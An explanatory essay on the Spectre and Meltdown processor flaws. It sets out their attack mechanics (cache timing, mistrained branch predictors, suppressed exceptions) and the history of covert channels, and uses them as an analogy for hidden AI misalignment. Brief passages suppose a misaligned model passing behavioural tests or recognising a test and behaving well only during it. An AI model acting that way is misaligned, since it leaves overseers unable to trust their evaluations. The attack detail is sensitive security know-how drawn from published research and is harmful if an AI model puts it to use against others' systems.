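# Spectre and Meltdown as hidden flaws, and whether AI misalignment could be hidden in the same way

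## What are Spectre and Meltdown, and what is a latent flaw?

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in the design of computer processors. Both let a program read data in the computer's memory that it should not be able to access. They became public on 3 January 2018. Google's announcement for general readers, *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), listed passwords, encryption keys and information open in applications among the data an attacker might read. In the technical account, Horn (2018), of Google's security research team, Project Zero, described three variants of one problem and named certain Intel, AMD and ARM processors as vulnerable. Other groups in universities and companies had found the flaws independently during 2017. They named variants 1 and 2 Spectre and variant 3 Meltdown.

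Together, the flaws affected almost every computer in use. Fortune (2018) listed phones, tablets, PCs and servers among the exposed devices. Meltdown looked at first like an Intel problem. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, described nearly every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially vulnerable, although the researchers had tested models only as far back as 2011. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) later listed most Intel and VIA processors, all of IBM's Power line and some ARM-based designs, including certain Apple and Samsung chips, but no AMD processors. Spectre affected a wider range of processors. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

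The location of the flaws mattered as much as their spread, because a fault in the processor lies beneath every protection that a programmer can write. Lipp and colleagues pointed out that cryptography, the operating system's permissions and antivirus software could not stop Meltdown, and that a full repair required new hardware. Their attack could copy protected memory at up to about 500 kilobytes a second. On a cloud server, where different customers' programs share one machine, the copied memory might belong to another customer.

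### One small program and the machine beneath it

A phone's address book is enough to explain the parts. Suppose that the app shows each contact with a coloured tile bearing the first letter of the name. When the user taps entry number n, the app runs something like this:

```
if n < count:
    letter = initials[n]
    tile   = tiles[letter]
```

Here `count` is the number of contacts, `initials` is the list of their first letters, and `tiles` holds the pictures. The first line is a safety check. Without it, a request for entry 5,000 in a book with 200 contacts would make the program read whatever is in memory beyond the end of the list.

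A processor's architecture is the specification of what its instructions do for the software running on it. For the address book, it specifies that a valid n puts a certain letter and a certain picture in place, and that an invalid n leaves both unchanged. It doesn't specify how long any of this takes. A processor is therefore considered correct if its results match the specification, whatever the timing. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea of correctness back at least to IBM's System/360 of 1964. It has been useful because programmers can write for one architecture and run the same program on a cheap chip or a fast one.

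The microarchitecture differs from chip to chip. It is the internal machinery of caches, predictors and buffers that a processor uses to implement the architecture. Nearly all of it exists to save time.

Most of the time to be saved is time spent waiting for memory. According to a primer from the computer maker Raspberry Pi, a modest processor core takes about half a nanosecond to run an instruction but up to 100 nanoseconds to fetch a value from main memory, long enough to run some 200 instructions. A cache, which is a small, fast store close to the processor, reduces the wait by keeping copies of recently used data and their neighbours. Two neighbouring reads that would take 200 nanoseconds without a cache take a little over 100 with one. In the address book, looking up the first contact under K requires a slow fetch of the K tile from memory, but the next lookup under K gets the tile almost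 at once. The architecture doesn't distinguish between the two cases, but a program can tell them apart by timing the read.

Processors also avoid idling by running instructions out of order. If one instruction is waiting for data, the processor runs later instructions that do not need that data. According to Hill and colleagues, Intel's Skylake chips can start four instructions per clock cycle and have as many as 224 in progress at once. So that the instructions still appear to run in order, the processor makes their results official only in the order the program lists them. Engineers call this last step retirement.

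The `if` in the address book gets in the way of this, because the processor can't tell whether the two lines below it should run until `count` arrives from memory. So it guesses, using a branch predictor that records how such choices went in the past. Since people tap on contacts that exist, the check has nearly always succeeded. The processor saves a checkpoint of its working values and runs ahead on the guess, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the letter and the tile are already there when `count` arrives. If it was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and discards the work, and Kocher and colleagues note that it has then lost little compared with doing nothing.

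Now suppose a request comes in for entry 5,000. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the value 5,000 places along, treats it as a letter and starts to fetch the matching tile. Then `count` arrives with a value of 200, so the check fails and the processor discards the results. Instructions that are executed but have their results discarded are called transient instructions. `letter` and `tile` are unchanged, but the processor does not restore the cache to its earlier state, and both Spectre and Meltdown depend on what remains there.

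### The barrier and the ways around it

The address book is one of many user programs that share the phone. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs beneath these programs, manages memory and keeps them apart. To enforce this separation, modern processors give each page (a small block of memory) a protection bit that determines whether user programs may read it or only the kernel may.

Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory in every program's address map so that the processor could switch to the kernel quickly, without loading a new map. Programs were not allowed to access the kernel's part of the map. Because that part typically covered all of the machine's physical memory, this one restriction protected everything stored there. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, said in Communications of the ACM's *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* (2018) that "kernel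 mode is generally considered to basically be God".

Meltdown bypasses this protection because vulnerable chips block the access only after transient instructions have used the forbidden value. Spectre works without bypassing it, by misleading the branch predictor so that a victim program transiently reads and exposes data it has permission to read.

In either case, an attacker has to recover the secret from discarded work, usually through a side channel, a route by which a victim unintentionally leaks information. Hill and colleagues give the example of TENEX, a 1970s operating system that compared a typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker who chose where in memory to place the guess could observe how far the comparison had gone, and so find the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduced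 the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

A covert channel is the same kind of route, used on purpose by a sender who is not allowed to communicate. The original *Meltdown* paper (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes its attack in these terms, with transient instructions as the sender and code that later times memory reads as the receiver. In the address book example, the message would be which tile comes back quickly.

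### Working to specification

Intel first responded that nothing had malfunctioned. In its slides for financial analysts, *Side Channel Analysis Security issue* (2018), it denied that the problem came from product errata, meaning departures of a chip from its specification, and described the processors as "operating to specification". An Intel press statement used the phrase "operating as designed".

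The researchers agreed with Intel on this narrow point, though it sounds like an evasion and was convenient for the company. Lipp and colleagues wrote that the security problem arises in the microarchitecture, not the architecture. A specification that leaves out timing cannot rule out leaks through timing. *Communications of the ACM* remarked that operating as designed "may actually be the problem", and *Why ‘Correct’ Computers Can Leak Your Information*, a commentary on the Spectre research, goes further and calls for a new kind of architecture that would cover such leaks. Intel's phrase does hide the fact that Meltdown came from a chosen design, in which the processor refused forbidden reads late. The specification allowed that flaw but did not require it, since AMD's processors run the same family of instructions and do not have Meltdown.

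Spectre and Meltdown are flaws because people need a processor to keep one program's secrets from another, even though neither violates the document that defined a correct processor.

### Latent flaws

A latent flaw is a defect in a system in use that causes no visible failure until something triggers or reveals it. The term comes from research on accidents. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, the psychologist Reason (2000) found that nearly every accident involves both active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers introduced earlier, often through decisions that were reasonable at the time. These weaknesses may lie dormant for many years before they combine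 with an active failure and a local trigger. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care research, gives the example of a hospital that buys several types of infusion pump and has no trouble until a nurse programs one as if it were another.

James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that move, and harm gets through only when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

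Much of this fits the processors. The features behind the attacks date from the 1990s. Running ahead and undoing the official results when a guess was wrong was a sensible way to gain speed, and Kocher and colleagues report that people had assumed the discarded errors didn't affect security. The trigger fits less well. In a hospital, people trigger latent flaws unintentionally when they get tired or mix things up, so each year without harm is some evidence that there are few flaws. The processors' leak is useful only to somebody who sets out to measure it, so they could run for decades without anyone learning a secret, and that record would be poor evidence of safety.

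Reason argued that active failures are hard to foresee, but that people can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong. When the most reliable organisations rehearse failures, he wrote, they "strive hard to imagine novel ones". Imagining new failures is the difficult part. An inspector who knows that mixed pumps cause errors can walk through the wards and count pumps, but an inspector of processors would not have known what to look for before anyone had thought of reading secrets out of discarded work.

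### Why a flaw may be unseen

A flaw can go unnoticed because nobody looked for it. Schneier's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* gives roughly this explanation for why the processor flaws went undiscovered for twenty years. In his view, the designers were not thinking about security and lacked the expertise, while the people who had that expertise were busy with ordinary software flaws. More scrutiny will expose flaws that were missed for this reason.

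Testers can also look hard and miss a flaw because they lack the idea that would reveal it. A tester could run the address book with every possible n and compare each result with the architecture. Every comparison would succeed, and more testing of the same kind would not help. Timing the tiles after a refused request would reveal the leak, but a tester who assumes that refused requests leave nothing behind has no reason to do that. Hill and colleagues find this kind of assumption in the chips vulnerable to Meltdown, whose design treated speculation as a black box that an attacker's code could not observe. Finding such a flaw takes a new idea, after which the test itself may take little effort.

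The remaining possibility is that the system hides the flaw by behaving differently during tests. For example, an engine controller could detect the test bench and clean the exhaust only there. An inspector can suspect the right flaw, measure the right thing and still get a false reading.

Processors do not conceal anything in this sense, because a vulnerable chip leaks in the same way whether a tester or an attacker is probing it. They are still opaque. Horn had to work out parts of an Intel branch predictor by experiment, and he warned readers that his account of the internals contained a lot of speculation.

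The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions its developers did not intend and would not accept. One way to look for misalignment is a behavioural test, in which a tester gives the model questions or tasks and judges it by its outputs alone, much as the imaginary tester of the address book compared results with the specification.

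Could a model pass every such test in use and still be misaligned, without anyone noticing until someone thinks of a way to detect it? The processors show that a widely used technology can carry a serious flaw of this kind for about two decades. They are a useful precedent for AI to the extent that the obstacle is not having thought of the right test. If a misaligned model could also recognise a test and behave well during it, the precedent would be too reassuring, because the right measurement gave a true answer about the chips once somebody thought of it.

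## How do the attacks read memory that is closed to them?

In each of these attacks, one transient instruction reads the secret and another leaves a trace of it in the cache. The processor never returns the secret directly, so the attacker works it out by timing reads of ordinary memory. Kocher and colleagues split a Spectre attack into three phases, in which the attacker prepares the cache and the branch predictor, transient instructions send the secret through the cache, and the attacker recovers it. Meltdown works in much the same way. The attacks differ in how they get transient instructions to read the secret, but they can all recover it the same way.

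### The cache as a transmitter

A byte has one of 256 values, from 0 to 255. To pass a byte through the cache, a sender and a receiver need 256 places in memory, one for each value, all of which must start outside the cache. The sender reads the place whose number equals the byte. The receiver then reads all 256 places and times each read. The number of the place that reads quickly is the value of the byte.

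The places must be far apart. A cache holds memory in lines of typically 64 or 128 bytes, so two places within one line would look the same to the receiver. Processors also fetch neighbouring lines in advance, which would produce false hits. Lipp and colleagues therefore gave each value its own 4,096-byte page. They call the whole one-megabyte block the probe array.

The attacks usually do the timing with Flush+Reload, which Yarom and Falkner (2014) presented in *FLUSH+RELOAD* as a way of spying on other programs. It relies on memory that two programs share. Operating systems save space by keeping a single copy of data that several programs use, such as a common library. The attacker removes one line of this shared memory from the cache (the flush), waits while the victim runs, and then reads the line again and times the read (the reload). A fast read means the victim used the line in the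 meantime. Their attack targeted the last and largest level of the cache, so the attacker and the victim did not need to run on the same processor core. From a single signature or decryption, it recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret key, and it also worked between separate virtual machines.

Yarom and Falkner used Flush+Reload as a side channel. In Meltdown it is a covert channel, because the attacker writes both the code that sends the data and the code that receives it.

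Lipp and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a secret byte of 84, the code for a capital T. The attacker first flushes the whole probe array from the cache. A transient instruction then multiplies 84 by 4,096 and reads the memory 344,064 bytes into the array, which brings one line of page 84 into the cache. The processor discards the instruction, but the line stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of the first line of every page in turn. Lipp and colleagues plotted these times on a scale from 200 to 500 processor cycles and found a single cache hit, at page 84. In round numbers, page 84 might take 200 cycles and every other page from 0 to 255 might take 400. On a chip running at 4 gigahertz, 400 cycles last 100 nanoseconds, about the wait for main memory described earlier.

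Individual readings vary, so the attacker needs a cut-off to tell hits from misses. Slides from a talk by Lipp (2018) contain a histogram of measured access times in which hits and misses form separate distributions. An attacker can make such a plot for a particular machine, choose a cut-off between the two distributions (perhaps 300 cycles in this example), and count anything faster as a hit.

The attacker spends most of the time reloading. With the round numbers above, timing all 256 pages takes about 102,000 cycles, or some 26 microseconds, which would limit the attack to roughly 39,000 bytes a second. Lipp and colleagues found it more efficient to send one bit at a time. The transient instructions touch a line to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0. To send 84, which is 01010100 in binary, they touch the line in three rounds out of eight. The attacker has to read the secret again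 for every bit, but needs only eight timed reads instead of 256, and the transient instructions take much less time than a timed read.

### Meltdown: a check that takes effect too late

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program contains all the code that leaks the secret. The program has no special privileges and doesn't rely on a bug in the operating system or any other program. The secret is in the kernel's part of the program's address space, where the protection bit forbids access.

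*Side-Channel Security* (Gruss, 2025), a set of lecture slides by one of the discoverers, starts with attempts that fail and builds up to the attack. A program that tries to read a byte at a kernel address gets an exception, a signal that makes the processor stop the program and call the operating system. The program can install a handler to survive the exception, but it still doesn't receive the byte, so up to this point the protection works as the architecture specifies.

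The next attempt places an extra instruction after one that is bound to raise an exception. The extra instruction reads a page of an array, and it should never run. But when the attacker times reads from the array, the timing shows that the page is in the cache, because the processor ran the extra instruction before it dealt with the exception. Finally, the attacker makes the choice of page depend on the forbidden byte, as in the example with 84.

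This works only if the forbidden byte reaches the later instructions. Horn conjectured that it might because the processor passes on a value from memory immediately and checks permission at the same time, since waiting for the check could slow down its reads. If the check failed, the processor would flag the instruction, and the flag would cause an exception later. Gruss gives the same cause.

Lipp and colleagues describe a race between the exception and the instructions that multiply the secret and access the probe array. The processor raises the exception when the forbidden read reaches retirement, the point at which results become official. If the instructions send their request to memory before the exception arrives, the attacker gets the byte.

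Afterwards the processor undoes everything that the architecture requires it to undo. It discards the secret and the result of the multiplication, and neither ever appears in the program's official registers (the small stores that hold its working values). By the specification's standard, the kernel's memory has stayed closed. But the line that the processor fetched into the cache stays there, and the attacker can then time how long that line takes to read.

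The attacker still has to deal with the exception, which would normally end the program. Lipp and colleagues list several ways to do this:

- The program can start a copy of itself, let the copy crash, and do the timing in the original.
- It can catch the exception with a handler and carry on.
- On some Intel chips it can wrap the read in a transaction, a group of instructions that either all succeed or all fail, and a failed transaction raises no exception.
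- It can place the read behind a wrongly predicted branch, so that officially the read never took place.

Suppressing the exception is much faster than catching it, because the processor doesn't have to make a detour through the kernel.

Meltdown worked on every unpatched operating system that Lipp and colleagues tried, including Linux kernels from version 2.6.32 to 4.13.0, Windows 10 and a version of Android. It also worked from inside containers, which hosting companies use as a cheap way to separate customers on one machine. These containers share a single kernel, so a program in one could read the memory of all the others.

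### Spectre variant 1: a bounds check guessed wrongly

Spectre makes the victim's own code read the secret. In variant 1 the attacker may contribute nothing more than a number.

The address book from the previous section contains the whole pattern. Suppose now that its few lines are part of a trusted program, that an attacker can send it requests for entry n, and that the attacker can also read the memory that holds `tiles`. Suppose too that each tile fills a page of its own, so that `tiles` can serve as a probe array. The attack then runs as follows:

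1. The attacker asks for valid entries several times. The branch predictor records that the check `n < count` succeeds.
2. The attacker gets `count` and the tiles out of the cache, for example by reading a large amount of unrelated memory.
3. The attacker asks for an n equal to the distance between the start of `initials` and the secret. If the list starts at address 10,000 and the secret is at address 15,000, n is 5,000.
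4. The processor has to wait for `count`, predicts that the check will succeed and runs ahead. It reads the byte 5,000 places along, gets 84, and asks memory for tile 84.
5. `count` arrives with the value 200. The processor restores its checkpoint and the program refuses the request.
6. The attacker times the tiles and finds that number 84 comes back quickly.

The attack works only if the processor fetches the secret before the check finishes. In Kocher and colleagues' example, the secret is therefore already in the cache, while the limit is not. The secret can be in the cache without any help from the attacker, for instance because the victim has just used a secret key for its proper purpose. On an Intel Core i7-4650U, the chip in a Surface Pro 3 tablet, Kocher and colleagues found that the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the reads.

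Spectre bypasses the bounds check, a software check that the programmer wrote correctly. It does not have to get past the hardware's memory protection, so a chip that stops transient instructions from reading kernel memory is still vulnerable. As in Meltdown, the only trace left afterwards is the line in the cache.

Being able to read `tiles` helps the attacker but isn't essential. The attacker can instead ask for a valid contact straight afterwards and time the whole request. If that contact's name begins with T, the program finds tile 84 in the cache and tends to respond faster. The attacker can narrow down the secret by trying contacts with different initials.

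A more serious limit is that the victim must contain code with this pattern and must accept a number from the attacker. When Horn published, he had not identified an exploitable example in existing software. He instead supplied the vulnerable code himself through eBPF, a part of Linux that accepts small programs from ordinary users, verifies that they are safe and runs them inside the kernel. Bounds checks protect the arrays in these programs, but the processor speculated past the checks. The attack worked with the default settings on his Intel test machine, but on one of his AMD machines it worked only after he had switched on an optional compiler within eBPF.

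Web browsers can be attacked in a similar way because they run scripts written by strangers. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that read private memory from the Chrome process in which it ran. Chrome already gave scripts a deliberately inaccurate clock to hinder timing attacks, so the script made its own clock from a second thread that did nothing but count.

### Spectre variant 2: a predictor trained by the attacker

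Variant 2 uses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs, so it doesn't need a bounds check. For example, when the user taps a button in a contacts app, the app might fetch from memory the address of the code for calling, texting or editing, and jump to it. If the address is slow to arrive, the processor predicts it from a table of earlier jumps, called the branch target buffer, and starts running the code at the predicted address.

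The attacker fills in this table from a separate program, which makes jumps that resemble the victim's and always sends them to an address the attacker chose. On the chips the researchers attacked, the predictor did not distinguish between the two programs' jumps. When the victim reached its own jump, the processor ran ahead with whatever code the victim had at the address the attacker chose.

The destination has to hold instructions that the victim may execute, so the attacker looks for a useful fragment, called a gadget, among those already present. Two instructions can be enough, one that reads from an address the attacker controls and another that accesses memory at a location that depends on the value read. The programmers who wrote the victim program and its libraries need not have intended this effect. Kocher and colleagues point out that most programs have several megabytes of shared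 library code in their memory, which gives the attacker plenty of code to search.

The researchers tried this on Windows with a small victim program that kept a random secret key. In a loop, the program loaded the start of a file, combined it with the key in a cryptographic calculation and called a standard Windows function for pausing. At the call, two registers happened to contain data from the file that an attacker could choose. The gadget was a pair of instructions in a system library of Windows 8 and Windows 10. One register determined which address the gadget read, and the other where it left the trace. The researchers could read the victim's memory even though the program had no programming error and they had not adapted it to help the attack.

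The difficult part was imitating the victim's jump closely enough. Horn concluded that an Intel Haswell processor predicts indirect calls from some or all of the low 12 bits of the instruction's address and a fingerprint of the last 29 branches the program took. His early attempts relied on a simpler predictor in the same chip and steered the victim less than 1% of the time. In a test where two copies of a program had the same addresses and recent branch history, the rate rose above 99%.

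He then used the method from inside a virtual machine, where he had administrator rights, to read the host machine's kernel memory. Cloud companies rely on the barrier between the two to protect their own systems from customers. The guest steered the processor's speculation so that host code read the memory. The barrier held in the ordinary sense, since the guest itself never gained access to that memory. The processor then returned to the correct path and discarded the results, but the trace in the cache again remained.

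Kocher and colleagues could mistrain the predictor from another thread on the same core, but they saw no such effect between cores.

### How fast the attacks leaked

The published rates range from a few bytes to more than half a million bytes a second, partly because the researchers measured different things.

| Attack | Source | Processor and setup | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2018 | Core i7-6700K, exception suppressed | 503 KB/s | 0.02% |
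| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2018 | Core i7-6700K, exception caught | 123 KB/s | 0.03% |
| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2020 | Core i7-8700K, secret in the nearest cache | 552.4 KiB/s | 0.009% |
| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2020 | Core i7-6700K, secret in the nearest cache | 515.5 KiB/s | 0.003% |
| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2020 | Xeon E5-1630, secret in the nearest cache | 466.3 KiB/s | 11.59% |
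| Meltdown | Lipp and colleagues, 2020 | Core i7-6700K, secret only in the third-level cache | 12.4 KiB/s | 0.02% |
| Spectre variant 1 | Kocher and colleagues | Core i7-4650U, unoptimised demonstration | about 10 KB/s | under 0.01% |
| Spectre variant 1 | Horn | Xeon E5-1650 v3, user program reading kernel memory | about 2,000 bytes/s | not given |
| Spectre variant 2 | Horn | Xeon E5-1650 v3, virtual machine reading the host's kernel memory | about 1,500 bytes/s | not given |

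The error rate on the Xeon E5-1630 was high because the attack ran fast. A slower version, which read 137 KiB a second, had no errors.

Meltdown's speed depends above all on where the secret is stored. On the same i7-6700K, the rate fell by a factor of about 40 when the secret was in the third-level cache instead of the one closest to the core. For data in no cache at all, Lipp and colleagues got less than 10 bytes a second on most systems, and 3.2 KiB a second after finding ways to bring the data closer. Horn had believed that Meltdown worked only on data in the nearest cache. Gruss later reconciled the two findings by explaining that the original attack leaks only from the nearest cache, but an attacker can often get other code to load the secret there first.

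Horn's figures for Spectre exclude preparation time. His variant 1 attack on kernel memory took about 4 seconds to start. The attack from the virtual machine took 10 to 30 minutes to start on a host with 64 GB of memory, mostly because it had to locate the host's kernel and its own memory. It also relied on one particular version of the host's kernel. Kocher and colleagues measured 10 KB a second in a demonstration where the attacking code called the victim's function within the same program, so that figure is a poor guide to the speed of an attack on somebody else's software.

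Even at the fastest of these rates, 552.4 KiB a second, copying 16 gigabytes of memory would take more than 8 hours. At 3.2 KiB a second it would take about two months. An attacker who knows where to look needs to read only a small part of it. Lipp and colleagues showed this with VeraCrypt, a disk encryption program that keeps its key in memory while it runs. They located the kernel, followed its list of running programs to VeraCrypt and read the key from that program's memory. Even at Horn's 1,500 bytes a second, reading a 32-byte key takes about a fiftieth of a second.

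For Spectre, finding the secret and usable victim code is a bigger obstacle than the leak rate. Gruss describes Meltdown as easy to reproduce and Spectre as hard, because only Spectre requires information about the victim's environment.

### A faulty design and a general technique

Meltdown and Spectre leave the same kind of trace but have different causes. Lipp and colleagues ran the harmless first stage of Meltdown, in which the "unreachable" instruction touches an array, on AMD and ARM processors, and it worked reliably. Those chips also run instructions past a forbidden read, but the researchers could not extract secrets from the ones they expected to be safe. Meltdown therefore works only if the chip also lets those instructions use the forbidden value.

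The Samsung Galaxy S7 that the researchers tested had four cores designed by ARM and four designed by Samsung, and Meltdown worked only on the Samsung cores. A manufacturer can remove the flaw and keep out-of-order execution, as Intel did with hardware changes in later chips.

No comparable choice separates processors with Spectre from those without it. Kocher and colleagues found the vulnerability in every processor they tested that uses speculative execution. For variant 1, the x86 chips alone included five generations of Intel processors, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, and AMD's Ryzen. Kocher and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a combination of widely used features, not to an error in any one component. In slides for a 2019 talk, they ask whether Spectre is a bug at all. They note that the branch predictor learns from past branches, as it should, and that speculative execution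 correctly restores the official state. The reads fetch data that the victim may read, and the architecture allows caches to keep what they fetch.

Kocher and colleagues argue that speculation would be unsafe even if discarded instructions left the cache unchanged, because almost any observable effect of speculation can leak a secret. For example, a discarded multiplication occupies the chip's multiplier for a time that may depend on the numbers involved, and a later multiplication may have to wait for it. Running nothing until every check is complete would stop Spectre, but it would also give up the speed that speculation provides. They suggest that future processors might track data fetched during speculation and keep it away from any instruction that could leak it, so speculation without Spectre may be possible in principle. Processors in 2018 generally had no such mechanism.

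Finding the two flaws would therefore have required different kinds of inspection. An engineer reviewing a vulnerable Intel chip one part at a time could have found Meltdown by asking whether a forbidden value can reach other instructions before the permission check takes effect. In the same review, the engineer would have approved every part involved in Spectre, because each works correctly. To find Spectre, the engineer would have had to consider how an attacker who could train the predictor and time the cache might use them together with the discarded work.

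## Why did the flaw go unseen for two decades when parts of it were known?

Chip makers check a processor heavily before they sell it, mostly by comparing a simulation of it with a reference model, a program that carries out the architecture's instructions one at a time with no caches and no guessing. Engineers run the same test programs on both and check that the official contents of registers and memory match. Many of the test programs are random, because random code reaches combinations of events that no engineer would think to test. For some parts of a chip, such as the arithmetic units, engineers can also prove mathematically that the circuit always gives the specified result.

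Comparing a chip with a reference model is a good way to expose one kind of security flaw. Christian (1996), in *Re: trusting the processor chip*, a mailing-list post about a study of Intel's processors, gave an example from an early revision of the 386. The operating system could block a program from using certain device addresses, with one permission bit for each byte. When a program tried to access four bytes at once, the chip checked only three of them. If a test forbids only the unchecked byte, the reference model blocks the access but the chip allows it, which exposes the flaw.

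Meltdown produces no mismatch between the chip and the reference model, because both block the forbidden read and leave the registers unchanged.

### What counted as a correct processor

The comparison deliberately ignores time because the definition of a correct processor has left it out since IBM's System/360 of 1964. Hill and colleagues call this definition Architecture 1.0 and say the definition itself is flawed, because a chip can satisfy it completely and still leak data.

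Intel's claim that its chips were operating to specification depends on this definition. In a white paper, Intel (2018) repeats the claim and also acknowledges that speculative operations can change the caches and predictors without affecting the architectural state. The two statements are consistent under Architecture 1.0.

Chip makers timed whole programs, because they sell chips on speed. If a discarded instruction left a line of data in the cache, those timings would show at most a tiny gain or loss of speed.

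The tests rested on the assumption, noted by Kocher and colleagues, that discarded errors were harmless. If a processor restored a register wrongly after a bad guess, ordinary programs would crash, so engineers had good reason to test the undoing thoroughly. They had strong evidence that discarded work left no trace in the state that programs can read directly, but that evidence didn't cover the cache.

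### How old is the flaw?

The figure of two decades is partly an inference. The discoverers count from 1995, the year Intel introduced the Pentium Pro, its first processor with out-of-order execution, but their tests don't go back nearly that far. In their original paper, Lipp and colleagues claimed only that the attack works on Intel designs "since at least 2010".

Dating the flaw to 1995 rather than 2010 assumes that the older chips handled forbidden reads the same way as the newer ones. That is plausible, but AMD's chips show that a processor can execute instructions out of order without being vulnerable to Meltdown. Only a test or the Pentium Pro's design documents could settle whether it also passed on forbidden values.

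The inference that earlier processors were vulnerable is safer for Spectre, because variant 1 needs only a processor that speculates past a check and a cache that keeps what speculation fetched. But the oldest Intel chips on which Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre are from the 2012 Ivy Bridge generation. The evidence is therefore experimental for about seven years of processors, and for earlier ones it comes from what engineers know of the designs.

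An attacker in the 1990s could have used the Pentium's built-in counter as a clock. It ticked with the processor, and Christian noted a warning that it might give programs high-resolution timing information. The leak was harder to measure then, though, because the gap in read time between cached and uncached data was smaller. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) points out that each improvement in caches since the Pentium Pro widened that gap by making cached reads faster.

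### Covert channels, 1973 to 1993

The idea that a computer can leak information through its performance is older than the processors affected by Spectre and Meltdown. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published a note on what he called the confinement problem. A customer who gives confidential figures to someone else's program needs to be sure that the program doesn't pass them back to its owner. Lampson argued that blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program can detect the pattern from how fast the machine runs. He introduced the term "covert channel" for such routes.

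The American military took the problem seriously. According to Hill and colleagues, the Department of Defense addressed it in its "Orange Book" of 1983 to 1985, which set the criteria for judging whether a computer was fit for classified work. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center published a manual for evaluators, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*.

Work on covert channels began to include caches at the start of the 1990s. John Wray's 1991 analysis of covert timing channels includes a case in which two programs load chosen memory locations into a cache, although according to a 2018 Stack Exchange answer, the cache serves there as a timing mechanism. In 1992, Wei-Ming Hu considered how one program could signal to another through the state of the cache.

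In all of this work, the sender is a program that already has the secret and is written to leak it. The processor only carries the message. Nobody had yet suggested that the processor might fetch a secret that the program was not allowed to read.

Some of these researchers also preferred a remedy that gave them little reason to study the processor more closely. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from 1992, concluded that systems in which one processor handles data at several secrecy levels seem "inherently either impractical or unsecure". It recommended a separate processor for each level, with only disks and network units shared. An organisation that follows this advice doesn't need to know exactly how a shared processor leaks. But commercial buyers kept sharing processors, and later shared them with strangers on cloud servers.

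### Did a paper from 1995 foresee Meltdown?

Soon after the disclosure, people found an old conference paper that seemed to have predicted the flaw. Dave B (2018) saw the paper mentioned in a podcast's show notes and shared it in *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!*, a post to a FreeBSD mailing list. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Schneier's remark that the flaw had taken surprisingly long to discover.

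Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, looked for properties of Intel's chips that would cause trouble in secure systems. By Christian's count, they gathered 102 reports of flaws in the 386, the 486 and the Pentium, including eight major security flaws and nine ways to make a machine unusable. They complained that hardware protection received far less scrutiny than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as chips grew more complex.

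Two passages support the claim of foresight. In one, quoted in the Stack Exchange question, Sibert and colleagues warn that caches are potential covert timing channels because a program can detect hits and misses "strictly from instruction timing", and they cite Wray for the method. They add that closing the channel would require extra cache flushing and could reduce efficiency considerably. The passage accurately describes the receiving half of Meltdown, and its warning about efficiency was fair.

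The passage that Dave B singled out is from a list of security flaws. It reports that prefetching, in which the processor loads instructions before it needs them, may fetch instructions that should be inaccessible when the chip runs in Virtual 8086 mode, a mode for old software. This is the closest thing to Meltdown in the paper, because the hardware crosses a protection boundary ahead of time. But the item as quoted is about fetching instructions, not data, and it describes no way for a program to learn what they are.

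The dates also count against the claim. Sibert and colleagues presented their work in May 1995, before Intel had released the Pentium Pro. They studied processors that ran instructions in order, so they could not have found Meltdown in them. The Stack Exchange answer reaches much the same conclusion, that the paper identified the channel but not the vulnerability.

The paper shows that having the parts close together does little to help people connect them. It describes the cache channel in section 3.10 and the prefetching flaw in section 4.2. Once Intel began selling chips that ran far ahead of their checks, a reader could have asked whether the cache channel might reveal the results of the prefetching flaw. Nobody published work on that question for more than twenty years.

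### From willing senders to unwitting victims

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, later one of Spectre's discoverers, showed that the time a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. The victim of such an attack does not deliberately send any information. Researchers did not steal keys this way through a processor's cache until ten years later.

Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* showed in 2005 that one program could spy on another through the cache of a Pentium 4. The chip had Intel's Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time and share its caches. Percival first showed that two cooperating programs could use the shared cache as a fast covert channel, and then that a spy program could use it to watch a program that was not cooperating. As the victim runs, it pushes the spy's data out of certain parts of the cache, and the spy can identify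 those parts by timing its own reads. If which memory the victim uses depends on a key, the pattern reveals bits of the key. Daniel Bernstein published a cache-timing attack on AES, the standard cipher, in the same year.

An attack like Percival's shows which memory a victim program touches but not what that memory contains, so it threatens only programs whose pattern of reads depends on a secret. Cryptographers could therefore rewrite their code so that the key no longer influenced which addresses it used. Kocher and colleagues later observed that such countermeasures considered only the instructions that a processor "officially" executed. The people who knew the most about cache leaks had made the same assumption as the chip designers, that only those instructions mattered for security.

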